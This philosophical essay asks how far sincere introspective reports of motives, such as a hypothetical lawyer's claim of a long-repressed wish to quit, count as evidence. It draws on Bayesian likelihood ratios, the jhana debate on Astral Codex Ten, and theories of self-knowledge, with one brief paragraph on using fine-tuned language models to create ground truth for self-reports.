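# Introspective Reports as Evidence of Motives, and the Case for Experimental Confirmation

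## What is being claimed when someone reports a motive?

A motive is a desire or aim that helps cause what a person does. People constantly report their motives, such as why they took a job or ended a marriage. Sometimes a person says she wanted something for years without admitting it to herself. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what such statements can establish. Some hold that a person can learn through introspection that she has a desire no test has detected. Others hold that without a test her claim is only a story, even if she is sincere.

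Calling a reported motive "only a story" can express several positions. In *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, Hubacher Haerle places at the extreme the psychologist Nick Chater, who holds that nobody can uncover a person's true motives because "there is nothing to find". The psychologist Timothy Wilson and the philosopher John Doris take a milder view. They accept that motives exist and that people sometimes name the right one, but they think people's beliefs about their own motives are so systematically prone to error that, Hubacher Haerle argues, even a correct one would hardly count as knowledge. A more modest doubt concerns method. In *Introspection*, Sackur (2026) recounts how early psychologists fought over whether thought can occur without any sensory imagery. They could only set one person's introspection against another's, and they learned from the deadlock that modern science needs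 public data. Someone who accepts that lesson can allow that a woman knows her own desire and still refuse to record it as a finding on her word alone.

Hubacher Haerle thinks that knowing one's motives is hard but possible. He stresses that the sceptic has to give up the idea that a woman who tells her friends why she became a philosopher and not an investment banker is talking about what moved her. On the sceptic's view, she is instead justifying herself, expressing her values, or looking after her reputation.

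### Ana's four claims

Ana is a hypothetical lawyer whose father was also a lawyer. For fifteen years she told everyone who asked that she loved her work. Now she says that she had long wanted to quit and had repressed the wish. This is an introspective report, a statement about one's own mind that the speaker presents as based on first-person awareness and not on watching their own behaviour. It is still an introspective report even if Ana is wrong about where her conviction comes from.

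Someone in her position can make at least four different claims, and in conversation they run together.

| Claim | Ana's words | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Present feeling | "I feel a pull to leave." | She has the feeling as she speaks and has named it correctly. |
| Standing desire | "I want to leave." | She is disposed towards leaving even when the feeling fades or her mind is elsewhere. |
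| Cause | "I stayed because I feared my father's judgement." | She had the fear, and it helped to keep her in the job. |
| Past hidden desire | "I had wanted to leave for years and kept it from myself." | She had the desire then, was unaware of it, and was unaware because it threatened her. |

The claims do not form a chain of entailment. Ana can want to leave without feeling any pull to leave this morning, for example. But each claim depends more than the last on things she cannot attend to while she speaks, so she needs more evidence for it.

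Introspection, as philosophers now use the word, fully covers only the present feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) limits it to states that are going on now or have just passed. A man may know that he was thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, but today he can introspect at most a vivid memory of having done so. Ana could misidentify even a present feeling, since what she takes for a pull to leave may be exhaustion. Still, if she is honest and uses words in the ordinary way, hardly anyone would ask her for further evidence.

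The question "how do you know?" becomes harder to dismiss when the motive is a standing desire. Byrne's *Knowing What I Want* opens with the philosopher Zeno Vendler's remark that asking someone how she knows she wants to go to the movies is as foolish as asking how she knows she is in pain. That sounds right for movies, but Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes a harder case. Katherine is standing by her son's crib when she hears the words "have another" in her head, and she cannot tell whether this is a desire, a question or a passing thought. She lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. She notices something that could be envy when she learns that an acquaintance is pregnant. She tries out the sentence "I want another child" to see whether she can settle on it, and she may not. Lawlor counts "Do I want to stay in this line of work?" among the questions that people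 routinely cannot answer straight off.

If Ana feels a pull to leave the law at the end of a week with an impossible client, she may still want to stay. A standing desire to leave would more likely show up in good weeks too, and have some effect on her plans. She also has to distinguish, as Lawlor does, between what she wants and what she should want. If she has concluded that she ought to leave, she may report that conclusion as a longing.

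The third claim is that the motive helped cause the action. Hubacher Haerle borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man signs a petition and says that admiration for its promoter was one of his main influences, though he knows that admiration doesn't justify signing. If admiration didn't help cause him to sign, he is wrong about his motive, however plausible it seems. In a detective story, the gardener can have a motive for a murder that the butler committed, but self-knowledge requires more than identifying a motive in that sense. For a belief about one's motive to count as self-knowledge, Hubacher Haerle requires at least that it identify something that really helped cause the action and that it not be right merely by luck.

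So Ana's fear of her father's judgement must have helped cause her to stay; it isn't enough that she remembers being afraid. If she answers "why did you stay?" by saying that the law is a respectable profession and pays well, she may be giving good reasons for staying that had little to do with why she stayed. She may also have had several motives at once, including the salary and a liking for her colleagues. Then "I stayed partly because I was afraid" can be true even if she would have stayed without the fear, while "fear was the reason I stayed" can be false. To judge either sentence, one has to know what the fear contributed, and she can't learn that from anything she feels today. In decades of experiments, people have misidentified the influences on their own choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers one interpretation of these results, that the causes of behaviour are not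 the kind of thing people can introspect.

The example also shows that a person can have a desire that is not a motive for what she does. Ana wanted to quit but did not, so unless that wish led her to do something else, such as turn down a partnership, it was not her motive for anything she did at the office in those years. If she is right, she stayed because she wanted to avoid her father's judgement.

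The last claim is the most demanding. A repressed desire must be kept out of awareness because it is threatening, and it must still affect feeling or action. Wakefield (2025) quotes Freud as saying that repression keeps an idea from becoming conscious without destroying it, and that the idea can still produce effects. Freud adds that the repressed is only part of the unconscious, so a wish that Ana had simply never thought about would not count as repressed.

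Ana cannot remember wanting to leave at thirty-two because, on her own account, the wish was not conscious. If she had consciously wanted to leave and told nobody, her memory of wanting it would be decent evidence. Instead, her evidence is indirect: her dread on Sunday evenings, her irritation when a friend changed careers, and the fact that the wish feels old and familiar now that she has it. Lawlor defends people's ability to find out what they want, but sets unconscious desires aside, commenting that probably nobody disputes that they can be known only by inference. Ana may now be aware of a wish to leave, but she has to infer that she had the same wish ten years ago. She also needs the causal claim that the threat kept her unaware of it.

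### What else could explain the report

Ana may be saying this because it is so. There are at least three other explanations, and none of them requires her to lie.

Ana may have formed the desire to leave only recently, perhaps after a birthday or her father's death, and believe it is older than it is because it is strong and feels like part of her. *Verdictive Organization of Desire* defends the view that a person's understanding of herself has a self-fulfilling aspect. If that is right, Ana's report could be wrong about the past but accurate about today, in part because making the report helped to make it true.

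Somebody may also have suggested the motive to Ana. A therapist might ask whether she ever really chose the law, and within a month she might seem to remember that she did not. The therapist may have noticed something real, so the suggestion does not show that Ana's report is false. But it could have led her to make the report whether or not she ever had the desire.

Her explanation may instead make a better story. "I was always meant for something else" is easier to live with than "I liked it and then I got bored", and it presents her resignation as honest where others might see a whim. According to Hubacher Haerle, Wilson thinks the purpose of talking about one's own motives is this kind of narrative self-creation. A story can serve that purpose whether or not it is true.

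These explanations can combine. Ana may have had a faint wish for years that a therapist's question made clearer and a good story exaggerated. She may also have been ambivalent throughout, loving the work and wanting to be rid of it. Hubacher Haerle's main objection to the sceptics is that they assume an action has one true motive. That assumption would force us to choose here between saying that Ana loved her job and saying that she wanted to leave it.

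### Sincerity and accuracy

A report is sincere if the speaker believes it and accurate if it is true. People who argue publicly about inner states often overlook this difference. *Contra Resident Contrarian On Unfalsifiable Internal States*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against another blogger's scepticism about jhana, a state that some meditators report, and about similar claims that are hard to falsify. That blogger opens with a comparison to people on TikTok who are "pretending" to have multiple personalities. Pretending is a matter of insincerity, but a meditator can be honest and still misdescribe what happened to her.

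Psychologists use the term confabulation for a false account of one's own mind or reasons that the speaker does not realize is made up. Because the speaker is sincere, confirming their honesty does not rule out confabulation. When people deny a prejudice that a reaction-time test appears to reveal, researchers have trouble telling whether those people are unaware of it or hiding it.

If Ana knew all along that she wanted to leave and told her colleagues otherwise, she hid the desire from them but did not repress it. Her claim to have repressed it requires her earlier denials to have been sincere. Anyone who believes her now must therefore accept that, for fifteen years, she could answer the question "do you want to leave?" honestly and get it wrong. Her present report may still be true, since people do correct their mistakes and she may have better access to the wish today than she had then.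 But nobody can defend that report on the ground that sincere people know what they want.

### Inside knowledge and the missing answer key

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains privileged access as being in a better position than anyone else to acquire knowledge about one's own mental states. Ana could be in a better position merely because she has been present for all her own working days. For the dispute over motives, it is more useful to define privileged access more strictly, as a way of knowing one's own states that an observer with the same outward evidence lacks. This access can be fallible. The philosopher Crispin Wright compared one possible kind of privilege to having one's turn with a kaleidoscope. If others want to know which colour dominates, the person looking into it is the one to ask, even though she may be colour-blind without knowing it.

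The alternative is self-interpretation, which means working out one's own motives from behaviour, circumstances and general beliefs about people. A man notices that he drives across town for Thai food and concludes that he must like it. If Ana reached her view in this way, her husband could have reached it too, possibly before she did. Lawlor's Katherine is somewhere between the two. She infers what she wants, as an observer would, but partly from images and inner words that no observer has.

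Testing how well any of these methods works requires ground truth, an independent record of the reported state against which to score the report. Sackur writes that when people's accounts of their mental processes conflict with the best model built from neural and behavioural evidence, the consensus in cognitive science is to treat the model as the ground truth. For attitudes such as desires, however, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no workable measure that philosophers generally accept as overriding the person's own report. These statements are compatible because Sackur's rule applies where a good model exists, and nobody has a good model of what a particular lawyer wanted at thirty-two. Her old diary and search history would be evidence, but they would also need interpreting.

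Language models help with part of this difficulty because researchers can sometimes create the ground truth themselves. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. What a model has learned is stored in billions of adjustable numbers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples, which changes those numbers and so changes its behaviour. Researchers can use it to give a model a preference, for instance for risky options over safe ones, and then ask the model about its preferences. Activations are different numbers, which the model computes anew for each text it processes. Researchers can read and alter them while the model runs. A model's preference or motive here means something that helps to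 cause its output, whether or not the model feels anything. Ana's rival explanations have counterparts here too. The training text is full of people explaining what they want and why, so a model can produce a fluent sentence about its own preferences without having the preference it describes.

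## When does a report of a motive count as evidence?

Evidence can support a claim without proving it. A wet umbrella in the hall is evidence of rain, even though someone may have rinsed it, because wet umbrellas are more common on rainy days than on dry ones. Similarly, Ana's statement that she had long wanted to leave the law supports her claim if people are more likely to say such a thing when it is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that support. It is the probability of the statement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the statement is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the claim.

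How much a hearer should end up believing also depends on what she believed beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for people like Ana. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before she speaks, that a lawyer in her position had a repressed wish to leave. If she had the wish, there is a 60% chance that she reports it. If she did not, there is still a 20% chance that she reports it, because a recent desire can feel old, someone may have suggested the wish to her, or it may make a better story. The report is therefore three times as likely if she had the wish, which raises the odds that she had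 it from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Of a hundred such lawyers, ten had the wish, and six of those ten report it. The other ninety did not have it, but eighteen of them report it too. So six of the twenty-four reports are true. Ana's report should therefore make a hearer take the idea much more seriously, but the hearer should still think she is probably wrong.

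Suppose instead that a therapist suggested the wish to Ana, and that half of the lawyers who never had it would report it after such a suggestion. Forty-five false reports then accompany the six true ones, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the probability that she had the wish is about 12%. Her report could still be true, but it is weaker evidence because she might well have made it even if she had never had the wish. This calculation assumes that suggestion leaves the rate of true reports at 0.6. If the therapist's question also helped people notice a wish they did have, and raised that rate to 0.9, the probability would be about 17%.

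In the version without the therapist, a former colleague who has not heard Ana's new account might recall that she twice let a partnership deadline pass, which she has forgotten. If letting the deadline pass twice is four times as likely for someone with a hidden wish to leave as for someone without one, the odds that Ana had such a wish rise from 1:3 to 4:3.

| What the hearer learns | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
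|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Ana reports the wish unprompted | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Ana reports it after a suggestion | 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 | 1.2 to 9 | about 12% |
| Ana reports it unprompted, and the colleague recalls the deadlines | 3 × 4 = 12 | 12 to 9 | about 57% |

Two people can agree on the ratio and still reach very different probabilities after hearing Ana. Someone who began at 1%, because she thinks repression is very rare, should move to about 3%, while someone who began at 50% should move to 75%.

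The rule also applies to silence. With the original numbers, the probability of saying nothing is 0.4 for a lawyer with the wish and 0.8 for a lawyer without it, so Ana's silence would have lowered the figure from 10% to about 5%. A hearer who counts an admission as confirmation of the wish cannot also count silence as a sign that the wish is deeply repressed.

### A thousand reports from one source

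Multiplying the ratios, as in the last row of the table, is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether Ana had the wish. Suppose she had remembered the missed deadlines and concluded from them that she must have wanted to leave. Her report would then rest on the deadlines, and a hearer who multiplied by 4 would count them twice. Similarly, her husband's opinion that she always wanted to leave adds no evidence if he got it from her last week.

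The same mistake is easier to make with crowds. Suppose many lawyers say they hid from themselves a wish to leave, and someone takes this as evidence that such wishes are common. If each report had a ratio of 3 and all were independent, ten of them would have a combined ratio of 59,049. Now suppose that if such wishes are common, every lawyer we ask will report one, and that if they are not, there is a one-in-three chance that every lawyer will report one anyway because a bestselling book has spread the idea. The first report has a ratio of 3. A thousand reports together also have a ratio of 3, because after the first we already know that either the wishes are common or the book has spread the idea, and the other 999 don't help us tell which.

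Surveys of dreaming suggest that large numbers of people can misreport their experience in the same way. Peels (2016) recounts in *The empirical case against introspection* that 29% of respondents to a 1942 questionnaire reported dreaming in colour, compared with 81% in 2003. Between the two surveys, films had gone from mostly black and white to mostly colour. Peels accepts for the sake of argument that the dreams themselves did not change much. If so, many honest people in at least one of those periods misdescribed their dreams, and anyone who judged by how many people agreed would have been badly misled.

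### What Ana has and what her hearer has

Ana and her hearer have different evidence. Her hearer has to allow that her report could be a lie or an honest mistake, but Ana can rule out the lie. Suppose that half of the false reports in the original example are lies and that all of the true ones are sincere. The probability that a lawyer without the wish believes she has it is then 0.1, so Ana's ratio is 6 and she can reasonably put the chance that she has the wish at 40%, while her hearer, reasoning just as well, stays at 25%.

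Ana also knows what her Sunday dread was like in more detail than she can convey. But retelling the story gives her no new evidence, though each telling may make her surer. Her husband may also have evidence that she lacks. For example, he may remember that she came home from a therapy session with the idea, while she now remembers coming up with it herself.

### The argument over strange experiences

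If the hearer stays at 25%, is he calling Ana a liar? In 2022 two bloggers argued over a similar question about reports of jhana, a meditative state. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, had found the reports credible partly because so many people made them. A blogger who writes as Resident Contrarian objected, and Alexander answered him in *Contra Resident Contrarian On Unfalsifiable Internal States*.

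Resident Contrarian pointed to groups whose members all report something and whom, he says, almost nobody believes. Besides the people on TikTok with multiple personalities, he named the "Spoonies", mostly young women with illnesses that doctors cannot diagnose, who trade tips on how to get a diagnosis. He also cited neurologists who saw a sharp rise in tics among teenage girls during the pandemic. Many of the girls at one Chicago clinic blurted out the word "beans", a tic they had picked up from a British TikToker with over 15 million followers. He complained that, by Alexander's standard, we would have to accept any claim we can't disprove if a few thousand people make it.

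The "beans" case is a good example of dependence, since those girls did not independently discover the same disorder. It does not show that they were pretending, because a girl could pick up a tic from a video and then be unable to stop. As one reader commented on Astral Codex Ten, people who already have the "script" for an experience may shape both the experience and their description of it to fit.

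Some of Alexander's own evidence is not independent either. He knows at least three people who say they have a second personality and live with it happily, but all three belonged to the same role-playing community, and some tried it after hearing about it from others. He made a better argument in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Can People Be Honestly Wrong About Their Own Experiences?* Suppose everyone who takes a certain drug says time is slowing down, including people who did not know to expect it. They could hardly have coordinated on the same lie, so something about the drug must be leading them to say it.

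His main argument against Resident Contrarian is historical. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton found that some people see vivid pictures in the mind's eye and others see none. The people without imagery had assumed that everyone else was speaking in metaphor, and they were sceptical when Galton told them otherwise. Synaesthetes, some of whom see each numeral in its own colour, were doubted too. When the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran began to study them, other scientists told him that synaesthetes were crazy or wanted attention. He showed people a field of 5s with some 2s hidden among them, and the synaesthetes found the 2s faster than everyone else. One would expect this if the 2s really looked different to them, but not if they were only speaking in metaphor or seeking attention.

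Alexander argues that someone who keeps doubting strange reports and keeps having to back down should start out less doubtful. Resident Contrarian had asked for a middle position, in which a listener can remain unconvinced without being seen as accusing anyone of dishonesty. Alexander replied that he was defending a prior, or starting probability, rather than a rule of etiquette, and that anything from 1% to 99% is a middle position.

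He is right that manners are irrelevant, since a polite listener still has to decide whether to start with a 1% or a 50% probability that a report is true. But his history lists only reports that turned out to be true. To get a prior from history, he would also have to count the strange reports that turned out to be false, and his list doesn't show how many there were.

### From experiences to causes

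Alexander defends the Spoonies' reports of pain by separating them from claims about its cause. He makes what he calls a wild guess that about 5% of Spoonies are consciously faking and about 45% have a psychosomatic condition. He insists that psychosomatic pain hurts exactly as much as any other. So a patient who says that her knee hurts is right, but she may be mistaken if she adds that something is wrong with the knee. Alexander also describes a patient whom several doctors had accused of making up symptoms. The symptoms were real, but their cause was discovered only when another doctor found a tumour the size of a tennis ball.

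In the earlier post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applies the same separation to emotions. A man says he is no longer angry about his father, yet he storms off whenever anyone mentions him. Alexander thinks the man reports his feelings correctly, since he feels no anger, but still has some trauma to deal with. This description fits Ana fairly well during her fifteen years of contentment. But it gives her no special authority now, because her new claim is about what lies underneath her feelings, which is what the man could not report. Alexander admits that his move is "kind of tautological", because whenever someone seems to be wrong about an experience, he can attribute the error to something else.

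A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raised the case of people with schizophrenia who say that someone is inserting thoughts into their minds. We can believe that the thoughts feel alien to them without believing that anyone put them there. Ana's statement, "I stayed because I feared my father's judgement", also combines a report of a feeling with a claim about what the feeling caused. Her causal claim is far less bizarre, so it deserves a higher prior, but her sincerity does not establish it.

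Part of Alexander's argument applies to reports of motives. Galton's sceptics treated their own lack of imagery as evidence about other people, and a hearer who has always known what he wanted would make the same mistake if he concluded that nobody hides a desire from herself. But the favourable history of the synaesthetes' reports does not carry over to Ana's. The synaesthetes were describing something that happened whenever they looked at a page of numbers, so Ramachandran could test them by showing them one. Ana is describing something that she says she did not experience, in a period that is over. Experimenters have also often found people wrong about the causes of their own choices, so a prior based on that record would be lower.

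### Doubts about present experience

Alexander himself came to doubt that people are always right even about what they are experiencing. He was bothered by a story about a woman who told a Tibetan Buddhist master that she had not had a thought for over a week. The master asked her to tell him when the next one came. Within about a minute she was noticing thoughts, and it became clear that she had been having them all along. She was probably sincere, because if she had been lying, she could have kept claiming to have no thoughts.

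Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, thinks that errors in introspection are normal. He takes it as familiar that people misjudge their motives and hidden desires, and challenges judgements about current conscious experience, which philosophers usually regard as safe. In one example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He looks inward, sincerely trying to find out, and finds no anger. He says that he is wrong, as he usually is in these situations, and that his wife reads his face better than he introspects.

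Schwitzgebel's example from vision is easier to check. Most people he asks believe they see a fairly wide area in sharp detail at any one moment, perhaps a square foot of desk. But if you stare straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side at arm's length, it has to come almost to the centre before you can tell a jack from a queen. The area of precise vision is about the size of a thumbnail at that distance. Schwitzgebel suspects people make this mistake because, when they wonder whether an object on the desk looks clear, they look directly at it.

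Schwitzgebel also describes a 2002 seminar at which professional philosophers spent a week discussing whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond mental images, inner speech and emotion. At the end, seventeen said that it does and eight said that it doesn't. Unless people differ enormously, some of them had been wrong all week about their own experience. Schwitzgebel thinks we stay confident in our introspection because nobody can show us decisive evidence of a mistake.

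He grants that it is hard to go badly wrong about a vivid pain, or about the redness of a bright object in front of you. Ana's "I feel a pull to leave" is somewhere between these and his hard cases. She needs to know only that the pull is there and what it is towards, not whether it is located in her chest or has a feel beyond the images that come with it. The case closest to hers is that of the dishes, where the mistake was a denial. If that case is typical, it gives more reason to distrust her fifteen years of saying "I don't want to leave" than her saying "I do" today.

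Kriegel (2013), in *A hesitant defense of introspection*, argues that introspection can be poor and still useful, like the human sense of smell. Raspberries are more likely to be nearby if you seem to smell them than if you don't. He requires that a person who seems to find an experience in herself be more likely to have it than a person who doesn't, and that a person who has the experience be more likely to seem to find it than a person who lacks it. As statements of probability, these two conditions are equivalent, since each is true exactly when the likelihood ratio is above 1.

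Kriegel sets this bar low on purpose, so his argument gives Ana less support than her defenders might hope. A ratio of 1.2 is above 1, but it would raise a hearer's confidence only from 10% to 12%.

His answer to one objection helps her case, though. Schwitzgebel pointed out that furious people are too consumed by their fury to introspect it. Kriegel replies that they only have to notice it more often than people who are not furious do, even if they usually miss it. Likewise, if only 6% of lawyers with a repressed wish ever reported one, and 2% of the others did, the ratio would still be 3.

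Kriegel also explains why even a decent introspective faculty would leave us less sure of our minds than of our surroundings. We constantly check sight against hearing and touch, but we have nothing to check introspection against, so we are like creatures that know their environment only by smell. There can be other sources of evidence about past desires, which is why the former colleague was a more useful source for Ana's hearer than Ana herself.

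Peels defends a stronger claim than Kriegel's, that people's introspective beliefs about how things currently seem to them are usually true. He only tries to rebut five arguments against the claim that draw on experiments and surveys, not to prove it. In one experiment, the psychologist Anthony Marcel asked people to report whether they felt that a light had come on. In later trials, they said "yes" aloud 58% of the time when it had and 40% of the time when it had not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. When they reported by blinking, the figures were 78% and 30%, a ratio of 2.6. When he told them just to guess, even their spoken answers improved, to 80% and 25%, a ratio of 3.2.

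Peels replies that the light was faint or very brief, and that getting ready to blink may affect what a person sees. The second point is stronger, because Marcel's ratios measure how accurately people reported the light, and people could have been wrong about the light but right about their experience of it.

He is less convincing about the field of vision. He says people may be wrong that they experience all the detail at once, but they are right that it seems that way to them. Schwitzgebel had already objected to this kind of reply, because "it seems to me" can express a judgement or describe an experience, and someone can misjudge how an experience goes. The reply also brings back Alexander's tautology, since no result could count as an error if every mistaken report becomes a correct report of how things seem.

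Peels responds to the dream surveys by saying that people who fill in a questionnaire about their dreams are remembering rather than introspecting. This defends introspection by attributing the error to memory, but Ana's claim about herself at thirty-two also relies on memory, so the defence doesn't cover it. Kriegel's defence doesn't cover it either, because he thinks we directly observe only our experiences, and Ana herself says the wish was not an experience.

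## How could people know what they want?

The likelihood ratio of 3 in Ana's example was invented, and the real one depends on how a desire leads to a report. If Ana has something like a gauge that responds to her desires, her report should count for a lot. If she infers them from her own behaviour, as a neighbour might, her report should usually count for less. Philosophers have defended both views and several others.

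### A detector for desires

John Locke thought that people perceive the workings of their own minds much as they perceive the things around them. Byrne describes the modern version of this inner-sense theory, in which each person has an internal scanner that detects her own mental states. If Ana wants to leave, the scanner registers the desire, she comes to believe that she has it, and she says so.

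The idea of an inner scanner fits the easy cases well. Byrne imagines Jim, who is sitting quietly in his cubicle and knows that he wants a cup of tea. To find out whether his colleague Pam wants coffee, Jim has to ask her or watch what she does, but he doesn't have to watch himself to know what he wants. A scanner connected only to Jim's mind would explain the difference. It need not be very accurate. Byrne points out that people can tell that they are anxious or depressed in a way nobody else can, without being especially good judges of it.

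Byrne objects that a separate scanner could break on its own. Someone with a broken scanner would still reason well and behave normally, but if you asked whether her shin itched, she could only say that it probably did, because she had just caught herself scratching it. Nobody like this seems to exist. The argument is weaker for desires than for itches, because many people cannot tell whether they want another child or a different career. But a scanner that fails so often on the desires people care most about doesn't explain much about how they know what they want.

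In principle, a scanner could detect a desire that Ana disowned, since it would respond whether or not she approved of the desire. A defender of the theory would then have to explain why the scanner detected nothing for fifteen years. It could also detect only the desire she has today, not the one she says she had at thirty-two.

### Looking at the options

Byrne prefers an account that doesn't require a special faculty for knowing one's own mind. It begins with a remark about belief by the philosopher Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the state of the world, not your own mind, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. If your answer is yes, you say that you believe it. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the belief to what it is about.

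Byrne turns the remark into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. The rule would be useless for finding out what other people believe, since your having a coin in your pocket hardly shows that Pam believes you do. But it is very hard to get wrong about yourself, because you can only use it on something you already believe. It therefore gives the right answer even when the belief is false. In *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, Roche (2023) gives the example of someone who thinks the Earth is flat and can use the rule to report that belief correctly.

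Finding out what we want takes a different question, because people often want things to be other than they are. Byrne and the philosopher Jordi Fernández propose that we ask what is desirable. In Byrne's example, a companion asks whether he wants to go to the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street, and he considers the merits of each. *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation* (Shimamura, 2021) describes the method as asking whether something is desirable and, if it is, concluding that you desire it.

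This version isn't guaranteed to succeed, because it works only to the extent that people want what they judge desirable. Roche argues that they usually do, and that we underestimate how often because the exceptions are more interesting. A father, for example, wants his children to be healthy and also thinks their health desirable. Roche thinks the desire and the judgement agree because the same interests influence both. His own interest in personal identity makes him want to watch the television series *Severance* and also makes watching it seem worthwhile.

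In *Knowing Our Desires*, the philosopher Lauren Ashwell describes exceptions in both directions. Lying on the couch, she accepts that exercise is valuable, since her doctor, her friends and the *New York Times* all say so, but she knows she doesn't want to do any. On another occasion she wants one more drink but thinks it would be a bad idea. Byrne can explain the drink case by counting a thing as desirable if there is something to be said for it. But this lower standard makes the exercise case harder to explain, because it also counts things you know you don't want to do, such as burning the family photographs to keep warm on a winter night.

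In Byrne's own couch example, he knows that a bike ride by the river would cheer him up but still doesn't want to go. He answers that someone in this state doesn't apply the rule, because he knows he intends to stay where he is, though he sees nothing desirable in staying. Shimamura replies with an example in which he isn't listless. One evening he thinks it desirable to catch up on Japanese politics, but he knows he doesn't feel like it and works on a paper instead.

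Roche accepts that the rule sometimes fails and says that people then rely on other evidence. In his example, Sinclair has decided to give up smoking and judges that a cigarette would be undesirable. But he keeps checking his watch before his break and cannot stop picturing a cigarette, so he concludes that he wants one. This reply is sensible, but it means transparency helps least when people want something against their better judgement, as they often do when they disown a desire.

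If Ana had used the rule at thirty-two, she would have asked whether leaving the law was a good idea. With a salary, a career and a father to please, she would probably have decided that it wasn't, and concluded that she didn't want to leave. Transparency therefore explains rather well how she could sincerely deny the wish for fifteen years. But it could also explain what she says now. If she has recently come to think that leaving would be good for her, the rule would lead her to report a wish to leave whether or not she had one before.

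In *Projection, desire and transparency*, Ashwell recommends that those who want to keep transparency look to how desires colour our experience of the world. The drink looks good even to someone who thinks it a bad idea, and exercise doesn't look good to someone who merely believes her doctor. Similarly, Ana might have noticed that other people's jobs looked attractive even while she judged her own to be better.

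Ashwell doubts that seeing something as desirable is enough for people to know that they want it. A person can like something without being motivated to get it, and to know whether she feels drawn to it, she has to attend to that feeling in herself. Children's talk about desires is also a problem for the idea. They talk about people's different desires at around two and a half, earlier than they usually talk about people's different beliefs. If they found out what they wanted by seeing things as simply desirable, they should often assume that everyone wants the same things.

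### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran, in his 2001 book *Authority and Estrangement*, also thinks that people answer the question "do I want this?" by asking what is desirable. But while Byrne treats Ana's judgement that leaving is worthwhile as a sign of a desire she already has, Moran thinks she makes up her mind in reaching that judgement, and then reports a desire she has just formed or endorsed. On his view, she can speak with authority about what she wants, as she can about what she has decided.

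Moran supports this with a case in which endorsement is missing. Someone tells a woman that she feels betrayed. She believes it, but she cannot endorse the feeling, and her view of whether she was betrayed does not affect what she feels. Moran says that the information might as well be about another person. Better evidence would make her more certain that she has the feeling, but it would not help her endorse it.

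Lawlor objects that Moran confuses what people want with what they should want. Someone can ask "do I really want this?" without considering whether it is feasible or good for her family. She can discover that she wants it and then decide against it. Moran himself excludes desires that simply come over people, such as those that accompany hunger, but Shimamura finds this arbitrary. After a marvellous piece of cheesecake, he craves another, although he expects to feel sick and blame himself later. He usually knows at once that he has such a craving, and his attention is on the cheesecake, as Evans would expect.

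If Ana could not endorse a desire to leave, on Moran's account she could have learned of it only the way she learns about other people's desires, for example from a therapist or by observing her own conduct. She may be in a better position today. If she has weighed her reasons and decided to go, "I want to leave" is true partly because she has made it true, but her decision is not evidence of what she wanted at thirty-two.

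### Working back from images and pangs

Lawlor starts with people who don't know what they want. If Moran is right, Katherine, who is wondering about a second child, has not made up her mind, so there is nothing for her to find out. But Katherine may feel that there is already a fact about what she wants, which she has yet to discover. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker suggested that a rational person can tell whether she wants something by answering the question "shall I give you that?" Lawlor replies that Katherine, if asked "shall I give you another child?", would have to see what images and feelings the question brought up.

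In Lawlor's account, a person notices what comes to mind unprompted, asks what is causing it, and infers the desire that best explains it. She can also prompt her imagination and watch what happens. When Katherine replays her daydreams, she may notice that the child in them is always just like the son she already has. She then concludes that she wants to have him again, and that having a second child would not be the same thing.

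Katherine wants to know why she keeps having these daydreams, not which desire would make them reasonable. Lawlor speculates that desires leave traces such as daydreams because attention is limited, and people are more likely to act on a desire if it causes images that catch and hold their attention.

Lawlor gives two signs that someone has identified her desire. The desire explains her earlier daydreams, and the daydreams change once she names it. Katherine stops asking whether she wants another child and starts asking how they might manage it. Being able to live with the answer is a less reliable sign, because some people dislike uncertainty so much that they cling to the first answer they think of.

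Ana can follow the same steps. Suppose that, besides her Sunday dread and her irritation at a friend's change of career, she remembers feeling relieved by a rumour that the firm might close, before she began to worry about money. She asks what could be causing all three reactions. She might want to leave the law, or only this firm. She might be exhausted, or she might like the law well enough but want her father to stop asking about it.

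She can test these possibilities by varying what she imagines. If the dread lifts when she pictures the same work at a better firm, she probably doesn't want to leave the law. If it lifts when she pictures a month of sleep, she is probably tired. Suppose it lifts only when she pictures a working day with no law in it. She tries saying "I want to leave", and over the next few weeks she finds herself looking up courses and no longer wondering what is wrong with her. The wish to leave explains more of what she has noticed than the alternatives do.

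This is the clearest way for someone to discover a desire they have not acknowledged, because Ana can find the desire without approving of it. She feels the dread whether or not she thinks leaving is a good idea, and whatever she has told her colleagues.

Ana can still get it wrong. People sometimes picture things they don't want, such as stepping off a high balcony, and Lawlor leaves open exactly how desires are connected to images. Ana can also choose only among explanations that occur to her. If all her friends believe that lawyers secretly long to write novels, she may not consider exhaustion as an explanation. A therapist's suggestion could give her new daydreams as well as an interpretation of the old ones. Even looking up courses is little evidence of what she wanted in the past, because she would also do that if she had formed the desire last month.

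To find out about her wish at thirty-two, Ana has to apply the method to her memories of that time. Lawlor sets unconscious desires aside, so applying the method to a repressed wish needs further argument. But Ana may remember that she dreaded Sundays even then and blamed her workload. That memory would be useful because she was aware of the dread, even if the wish was unconscious.

### Feelings that people miss

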